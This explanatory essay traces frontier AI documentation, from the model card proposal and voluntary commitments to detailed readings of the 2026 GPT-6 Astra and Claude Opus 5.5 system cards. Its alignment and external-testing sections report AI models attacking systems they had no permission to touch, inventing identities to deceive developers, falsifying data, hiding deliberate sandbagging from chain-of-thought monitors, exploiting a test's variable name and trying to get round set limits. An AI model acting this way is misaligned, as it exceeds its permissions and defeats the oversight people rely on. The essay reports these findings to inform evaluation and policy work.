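# Technical reports for frontier AI models, and what is lost when a generation is released without one

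## Model cards, system cards, technical reports and the promises to publish them

A company that releases a new AI model usually publishes a document about it, called a model card, a system card or a technical report. The document may fill two pages or more than a hundred. It covers some mixture of what the model is for, how the company built it, how it scores on standard tests, what harm it could help someone do, and what the company has done to prevent that harm.

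These documents matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when they come out. Most frontier developers keep secret the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour), the training data and their internal test records. Outsiders can question the released model, but they rely mainly on these documents to learn whether the developer tested the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and how thoroughly.

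Laws in some places now require this kind of documentation, but the practice began earlier and grew out of a research proposal and a series of voluntary promises. Google researchers wrote most of the proposal, and the company joined in the promises. Google later released Gemini 2.0, a generation of models that had no report of its own.

### The 2019 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine learning model come with a one- or two-page record called a model card. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the paper appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They argued that people who obtained a trained model learned very little about where it would fail, so failures were discovered only once the model was in use. As an example, they cited commercial face recognition systems that failed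 to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Other industries documented their products better. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets, and since 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

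The card has nine sections:

- Model details: the developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence and an address for questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and the uses outside the model's scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments (a type of camera, say) and environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them.
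- Evaluation data: the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any processing.
- Training data: the same information about the training data, where the developer can give it.
- Quantitative analyses: the results for each group, and for combinations of groups such as older women.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and the steps taken against them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

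The quantitative analyses are central to the proposal, because a good overall score can hide poor performance for one group. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show this. The first documents a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card lists suitable uses, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, and unsuitable ones, such as reading emotions. The second card gives results for two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on terms such as "lesbian" and "gay", and version 5 treated the terms more equally. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a developer should update the card with each release, since a model can change drastically between versions.

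Each classifier does one job. A developer can list the right and wrong uses of a smile detector in a few lines and show its errors in a chart. Mitchell and colleagues meant the form for any trained model, but it fits narrow ones best. A chatbot that writes code, summarises contracts and answers questions about chemistry has too many intended uses to list briefly. Its most harmful output may also be a correct answer to a dangerous question. A developer could mention that risk under ethical considerations, but the form has no field for a test of it.

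The proposal listed many intended readers: machine learning practitioners, other model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations thinking of adopting a model, and people affected by a model's outputs, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Affected people have probably gained least. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than them. Model cards still spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that having a card moderately affected how often people downloaded a model.

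From the start, Mitchell and colleagues did not expect developers to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that some could not describe their training data in detail. They asked those developers for at least basic information, such as how the data divide among groups of people. Their own toxicity card lists its training data as proprietary and adds a short description. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. So they wanted other checks alongside the card, including third-party audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

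### How language models changed the documents

Developers at first usually described large language models, the models behind chatbots, in research papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, for example, gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, or weights) and the sources of its training data, so a well-funded reader could try to build something similar.

OpenAI departed from this custom in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and then adjusted with human feedback. The report gives no further details of the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models but did not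 match these reasons to the items it withheld, which makes the decision hard to assess. Safety might justify withholding a training method that others could copy. It is less clear why it would justify withholding a general account of the data, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI thought it did. OpenAI also planned to give more technical detail to selected third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

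The report still described the model's capabilities, limitations and safety, and OpenAI published a system card with it. Unlike a model card, a system card describes the model as the developer deploys it, together with its instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring for misuse. The same model may be fairly harmless behind good safeguards and dangerous without them, for example if somebody steals the weights. For frontier models, much of the card covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A government institute or another outside body does some of this testing.

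| Document | Subject | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model | Intended use, data, test results, limitations and safety performance, in a short fixed structure |
| System card | A model as deployed, with its safeguards | Safety tests, risks and protective measures, often at length |
| Technical report | A model or a family of models | How the developer built it, how it performs and how the developer tested it, in the form of a scientific paper |

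Developers do not keep to these definitions. OpenAI's "technical report" on GPT-4 omits most of how the company built the model. Google summarizes its dangerous capability results in its model cards, and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, refers readers to separate "safety reports" for the full results. The governments that later asked for documentation used the terms "reports" and "transparency reports", which could mean any of these documents. A reader has to look at a document's contents, not just its title, to know whether a model is well documented.

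### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A dangerous capability result, such as a model solving four of ten hacking exercises, is hard to interpret without a standard to compare it with. Several developers have therefore adopted a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which abilities would call for extra protection, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, making it the third frontier company to adopt such a policy, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary.

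Google's framework is based on critical capability levels (CCLs), which are levels at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) defined them by identifying the main ways a model could cause harm in a given field, and then the minimal set of capabilities it would need to do so. One of the original cybersecurity levels was the ability to enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

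Google runs early warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a critical capability level (CCL), and sets an alert threshold below each one. Google DeepMind (2024) committed to running these tests often enough to have notice before a model reaches a CCL. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how near it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which will usually include tighter security for the weights and stronger safeguards in the product. If a model reaches the CCL itself, the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept that argument before the model goes to outside users. The same version introduced tracked capability levels in some fields, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

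The arrangement depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that stays below the alert threshold in a weak test may be more capable than the result suggests. The arrangement also depends on judgment. If a model crosses an alert threshold and Google concludes that it is still far from the CCL, Google's response may include moving the threshold. Google may also take into account that rival models on the market are just as capable and less well protected when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both allowances are defensible but easy to abuse. The commentary on version 3.1 judged the update an improvement, but called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

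A published report would let outsiders see how Google had used that discretion, but the framework does not oblige Google to publish one. Its section on disclosure mainly concerns governments. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the authorities. The promise to inform the public about each new model appears in the voluntary commitments instead.

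### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. The official text does not name them, but Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

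- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities;
- significant limitations in performance that affect where people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

The one express exception is that a company has to report on dangerous capabilities only as far as it can responsibly do so in public. This is sensible where an attacker could learn from a detailed result, but each company decides for itself what is responsible.

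The commitments cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every later flagship model falls within scope. If it means the time of each release, a company owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than every model already on the market. The named examples favour the first reading, but the wording does not rule out the second. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

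The G7 governments followed on 30 October 2023 with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (G7, 2023). The code names no signatories, so it is a weaker basis for holding any one company to account. The governments call on organisations to follow it and describe it as voluntary guidance. It applies to "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", a category without a fixed boundary. Under its third action, organisations should publish transparency reports on "all new significant releases". The suggested contents are close to those of the White House list: details of safety evaluations, capabilities and limitations, effects on society and the results of red-teaming (attacks by testers acting as adversaries).

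The code goes further than the White House text by asking developers to evaluate risks to human rights, keep their reports up to date, and make them clear enough for users to interpret a system's output. It has no specific exception for the reports, but one is hardly necessary, because the code asks organisations to act in a manner "commensurate to the risks" and lists the reports' contents as examples. The G7 governments also committed to developing ways to monitor compliance.

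Companies made the third set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals its best rival is covered. As under the White House text, a smaller and cheaper model from the same generation may not be.

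The main product of the Seoul summit was the safety framework. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish one by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model. Google had published its framework four days before the announcement. Others missed the deadline, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that studies frontier model safety, showed seven signatories without a framework in March 2025, including Mistral AI, NVIDIA and Zhipu AI.

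Reports on individual models get much less space. In a list of best practices, the companies affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", without further detail on what a report should contain. In a separate paragraph, they promised public transparency about how they carry out their risk management. This promise has the broadest exception in any of the three texts. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. It should then share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as its home government, much as OpenAI had proposed to do with GPT-4.

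Only the Seoul text contains a deadline, and it applies to the framework. None of the three texts sets a date for a report on a model or defines "release". Developers release models in stages. Google, for example, often opens a model to the public as an "experimental" or "preview" version before it announces general availability, its term for the finished product. The texts therefore leave unclear whether a report is due when the public can first use a model or when the company calls it final.

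There is a good case for publishing the report when the preview is released. The White House text gives as its reason that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and that includes people who use a preview. Its introduction describes a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, which includes testing them and publishing the results. The G7 code asks for the red-teaming results that bear on whether a system is fit to move beyond the development stage. However, a company can argue that an experimental model is still in development and that only the final version is a "significant" release. Publishing at the time of the preview seems to fit the purpose of the commitments better, but their wording doesn't rule out a later report. The timing became a matter of dispute in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 to the public before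 publishing its model card.

Google's rules on when to test its models have become more exact than any promise about when to publish reports. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, a schedule not tied to release dates. The 2026 version of its framework requires an assessment against the critical capability levels before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It counts any release outside Google as external, but allows an exception for low-risk cases such as a small group of trusted testers. A preview open to everyone is therefore an external deployment, so Google should have its results by the day the public first gets a new frontier model, but the framework sets no date for publishing them.

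## What a full report contains: two system cards from 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Each company published a system card on the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 cover many of the same topics, and both open with a summary of the main findings. OpenAI also put its summary on a separate web page, *Safety overview* (2026), for people who will not read the whole card.

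Few people need every part of a full report. The table lists the question each part answers and its most likely readers. "Deployers" are companies that build the model into their own products or operations.

| Part | Question | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Training and data | What did the developer make the model from, and how? | Researchers, rival developers |
| Capability benchmarks | How well does the model do useful work? | Deployers, rival developers, the press |
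| Content-safety tests | How does it handle harmful or sensitive requests? | Deployers, especially those with young or vulnerable users |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Could it help someone cause severe harm? | Governments, safety researchers |
| Alignment tests | Does it stay within its instructions when it works unsupervised? | Researchers, deployers of agents |
| External testing | What do people outside the company find? | Governments, researchers, the press |
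| Safeguards | What prevents misuse of a dangerous ability? | Deployers, governments |
| Release decision | Why did the developer accept the remaining risk? | Governments, rival developers |

### Training and data

OpenAI's description of how it made Astra is two short paragraphs long. The company trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to write a chain of thought, a long series of working notes, before it answers. The description contains no numbers and leaves out the parameter count, the amount of computation and the sources of the data. OpenAI gives no reason for leaving these out, though in 2023 it cited competition and safety when it withheld similar details about GPT-4.

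Anthropic's summary introduces Opus 5.5 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5 and then describes the tests. It too omits the parameter count, the computation and the data sources without giving a reason. Commercial secrecy is the likely explanation in both cases. Anthropic certainly worries about copying. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company prevents some customers from editing the model's earlier context, because rivals could use that method to extract its capabilities. But a parameter count would help a rival much less than that method, so the worry only partly explains the omissions.

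The omissions also make some of the safety findings harder to assess. Astra can control the content of its chain of thought much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause. The company is "quite confident" that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible and "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought when it graded the model in training. Outside researchers cannot check either statement, because OpenAI's description of the training leaves out the architecture and the details of the grading.

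Some of the most useful facts about training appear among the test results. OpenAI notes, for example, that it built two of its alignment tests after Astra's training was complete. In one test of resistance to attack, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Researchers need to know this because a model that was trained on similar questions may do well on a test for that reason alone.

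### Capability benchmarks

Deployers comparing models, and journalists covering a launch, usually start with the benchmark scores, which companies also advertise outside the system card. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. For Opus 5.5, Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line tasks, against 57.9% for Astra. Astra did better on two other benchmarks in Anthropic's comparison, one in business automation and one in scientific work. Anthropic cautioned that small differences in scores no longer reliably reflect differences in real use.

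The ExploitBench score shows what a card can add to a launch post. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and must produce a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns in the card that the score may be inflated because Astra's training data may have included some of the flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the given flaw but succeeded by recalling a different one from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version and found two previously unreported flaws. The improvement therefore looks real, although the 100% score makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

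Scores also depend on how the developer marks the answers. Astra's raw score on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, was 68.2. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the marking scheme, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points to 64.7, compared with 60.5 for Sol. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, because it had set up the original tests wrongly. It has also added appendices on later products to the card. Anyone who quotes a score from a card like this should note the date of the version.

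### Content safety and resistance to attack

Content-safety tests measure how a model responds to requests involving self-harm, violence, drugs and similar subjects. They also measure overrefusal, which is a problem for a deployer whose customers ask legitimate questions about those subjects. OpenAI builds its main test set from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and runs it without the finished product's filters. The error rates are therefore much higher than a deployer would see in ordinary use, but they are suitable for comparing models. OpenAI found Astra equal to or better than Sol across its safety tests.

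Anthropic's results were more mixed. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly when people asked about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent (a model that uses software and runs commands by itself), it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped with legitimate and dual-use security work most often. Both results probably come from a lower general tendency to refuse. Anthropic ran these agent tests without its production safeguards, so the results apply more to the model than to the product.

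People who deploy agents also need to know about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. Both tests show a large improvement, but Gray Swan's estimate is more relevant to a bank or a hospital because a real attacker can keep trying.

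### One dangerous capability result from start to finish

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention.

OpenAI's hypothesis about the threat at the High level is that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that experienced scientists use when an experiment goes wrong. One of its four tests of this skill is a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement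 and no false ones.

To elicit what the model can do, OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task) where it thought them relevant. It calls the results a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also trained Astra to decline some questions of this kind, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer even when the model knows the right one. OpenAI therefore gives two scores for Astra, 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with all of them counted as correct. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions.

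The threshold comes from human experts. SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, whose average was 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and used it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra was far above it on either score. OpenAI then considered the result together with the other three tests:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
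|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It added that laboratory studies with real people might eventually change this conclusion.

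Most of these steps involved a judgment by OpenAI. It chose practical skill as the obstacle that matters, and the 80th percentile of experts as the standard for a risk that concerns novices. Its treatment of refusals decided one of the four results, since Astra passes the tacit knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct answers. By contrast, SecureBio excluded refused questions when it ran its own virology test on a pre-release version, and got 57.8%. A multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge also can't show how much a novice would achieve with the model's help, and OpenAI's word "precautionarily" reflects this gap.

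These choices mostly push towards caution, and a mistake would leave Astra with more protection than it needs. At the Critical level, which OpenAI concluded Astra does not reach, a mistake could leave it with too little. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design, and Astra passed none of them. It came closest when predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI wrote that thresholds for the other three tests were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the thresholds as it learns more. If they are too high, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

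OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in a test it was retiring, in which the model had to find the one protein in five that would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know how many correct answers there were, but some interim versions worked this out from a variable name containing "single_true". Astra scored 0.0% on this test, and Sol, the older model, scored 7.6%.

Anthropic draws a similar line under different names. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to new ones. It bases the CB-2 judgment on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, with Fable as the version for general use. Anthropic had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered enough to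 rule out CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of those weaknesses, so Anthropic reached the same conclusion.

The two companies therefore roughly agree on where their models stand in biology, but they use different methods to reach that conclusion. A numerical threshold is easy to compare with a score, although someone has to choose the number. A comparison with an earlier model can take account of failures that a score would miss, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgment. Anthropic had used a similar comparison for Opus 5 in July. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought this sensible for models of similar ability, but complained that the tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative and that the company was now relying on "vibes".

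Both developers also test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks and speed up AI research. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, but saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. On AI research, OpenAI judged that Astra does not reach High. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of development in its internal measures that it could attribute to AI. A government could not use these labels to rank the two models by danger, because the companies use different tests and definitions.

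### Alignment tests

An aligned model does what its developer and users intend, even when nobody is checking. This matters most to companies that leave agents to work alone for hours. It also became urgent for OpenAI after its earlier models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI built one test in response. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted an easier target in a nearby part of the system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. In its launch post, OpenAI reported 48% and 0% for what appears to be the same test, without mentioning the level of effort. OpenAI cautions in the card that the result covers only two planted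 services in unusually difficult hacking problems and is little evidence about other tasks. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its caveats on the alignment tests.

A broader test used 54,218 real coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI gave each model the earlier part of the conversation and let it continue, while another model simulated the results of its actions. An automated monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, or 0.063% and 0.135% of tasks. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the cases where either model expressed this suspicion and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for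 Astra. That is reassuring, although OpenAI could exclude only the cases where a model wrote its suspicion down.

The card also contains bad news. Developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra's is harder to monitor than Sol's. In one experiment, OpenAI told the models to answer questions on dangerous subjects badly on purpose and to hide that they were doing so, which researchers call sandbagging. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This weakens the biology results, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. However, OpenAI had told Astra to underperform, so the experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

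Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit, in which the model goes through simulated scenarios while other software looks for bad behaviour. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit used about 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. According to Mynavi News, Opus 5.5 made about 85% fewer attempts to get round the limits set for it than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The remaining attempts were all of low severity, and the model reported them itself. The 85% is a relative figure, so a deployer would also want to know how often such attempts occur. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, and acknowledges that the testing still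 has limits.

### What the outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Astra would leave the bounds of a hacking exercise. It simulated difficult exercises in which an internet connection seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. These actions included writing harmful code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive its developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. Because the exercises were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, AISI could not tell how far it would behave the same way in reality.

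This result should be read alongside OpenAI's 0% on the planted prize. Both tests checked whether Astra would attack systems outside its task, and the results were quite different. A reader who saw only the internal test would have a much better opinion of the model. OpenAI deserves credit for printing both results, but they appear in different parts of a long section, so readers have to connect them for themselves.

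Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

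Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 to outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had API access to the model for 10 business days, under an unpaid agreement, and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted its summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

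Anthropic says the external findings are consistent with its own conclusion on AI research. METR says that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and that its summary does not assess the model's alignment. The two statements are compatible, but METR's work supports a narrower claim than a journalist or policymaker might infer from the phrase "external testing".

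### Safeguards and the decision to release

A developer that finds a dangerous ability has to explain how it will respond. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a security company that pays for the new model will often get answers from the old one unless Anthropic verifies it for wider access. Biology researchers can apply to a similar programme. Anthropic acknowledges that its cyber filters block too many harmless requests and describes the wide safety margin as temporary. It has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards that would allow the worst kinds of misuse.

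Inside the company, OpenAI encrypts the stored versions of Astra, monitors the model whenever it uses tools, and alerts staff who can stop the work. It extended similar monitoring to outside users when it released the model. In one test the card reports, OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted prize, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. In another, OpenAI told it to do coding work badly and conceal this, and the first layer of the production monitor caught 2.1% of cases. These results suggest that the monitoring is much better at catching conspicuous attacks than quiet underperformance.

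OpenAI still decided to release the model. It argued that Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol, and that good behaviour matters more than monitoring for protecting against a misaligned model. Those priorities are reasonable, but the evidence for good behaviour comes largely from tests, and Astra is both more likely than Sol to suspect a test and more capable of hiding its reasoning. OpenAI discusses both problems in the card and still judges the evidence strong enough. It also promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but its discussion of monitoring does not specify the limit. Governments and rival developers would find that limit more useful than most of the numbers in the card, because it would show when OpenAI would hold a model back.

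eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* also focused on the difficulty of monitoring the model, and called OpenAI's safety disclosures more consequential than the gains in performance. The article relied on OpenAI's own account of its tests.

Anthropic's case for release relies more on earlier decisions. Opus 5.5 resembles Mythos 5.1 in the most dangerous fields, and it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. For the risk that the model itself might cause a catastrophe, Anthropic repeats its overall assessment of "low" and refers readers to a risk report from August 2026. Anthropic expects to publish such a report every three to six months to cover aspects of risk that the card for each model does not. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to repeat a long argument at every release, but a government official who wants to examine the "low" assessment also has to read the risk report, which was published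 before Opus 5.5 came out.

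## Gemini 1.5: a generation with a full technical report

When Google launched its Gemini series in December 2023, it published *Gemini*, a long technical report on the models' design, training and test results, and promised to expand it before the largest model became generally available. Google also published a long technical report when it launched the next generation, Gemini 1.5, and this time it kept expanding the report after the launch.

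Google (2024) announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February and invited developers to sign up for a private preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model. Its main novelty was a very large context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis, Google's chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind, gave its size as up to 1 million tokens, or more than 700,000 words, compared with 32,000 tokens for Gemini 1.0. They also linked to a technical report, "Gemini 1.5: Unlocking multimodal understanding across millions of tokens of context". Google opened a public preview in April at a conference in Las Vegas (Tech.co, *Everything to Know About Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 Public Preview*, 2024). The first version of the report therefore came out about two months before most people could try the model.

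Synthedia's *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research* compared two later versions. A copy dated 25 April 2024 had 77 pages, and the copy on Google DeepMind's server in May had 153. Google had added Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, and a good deal besides:

- In April, Google had used 406 prompts to test how well the models follow instructions. By May it had added 1,326 prompts, which were longer and contained about eight instructions each on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed 90% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 59% of the long prompts.
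- Google had also trained a version of 1.5 Pro that specialised in mathematics and had extra time to work on each problem. It scored well above Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo on several sets of problems, though Synthedia found it unclear how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the extra time.
- There was new material on expert-level questions, tool use, translation and video.

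Synthedia objected that Google had replaced the file on its server without marking the version, which made it hard to know what the company had added and when. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list gives dates for the later models but not for the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 cards.

### Design, data and hardware

Gemini 1.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Its network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token to only some of them. This lets a developer enlarge a model without a matching rise in the cost of running it, as Google explained in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on a later generation. Flash has a more conventional design that uses the whole network for every token. Google trained it partly by distillation, teaching it to imitate the larger 1.5 Pro.

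Google disclosed much less about the training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the expanded version section by section in his post *The Gemini 1.5 Report*. The only statement he found about pre-training, the first and largest phase, was that Google had used a wide variety of data and several groups of 4,096 of its own TPUv4 chips in more than one data centre. On fine-tuning, Google mentioned human preference data and referred readers to the Gemini 1.0 report. Readers could not work out from this how much data or computing power went into the model.

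Mowshowitz welcomed the secrecy and remarked that Google seemed to be learning to keep its competitive advantages. His reaction is unusual, but it is compatible with wanting more information about safety, because a description of training methods can help rivals build stronger models, while a safety result mainly helps people judge a model that already exists.

### The long-context tests

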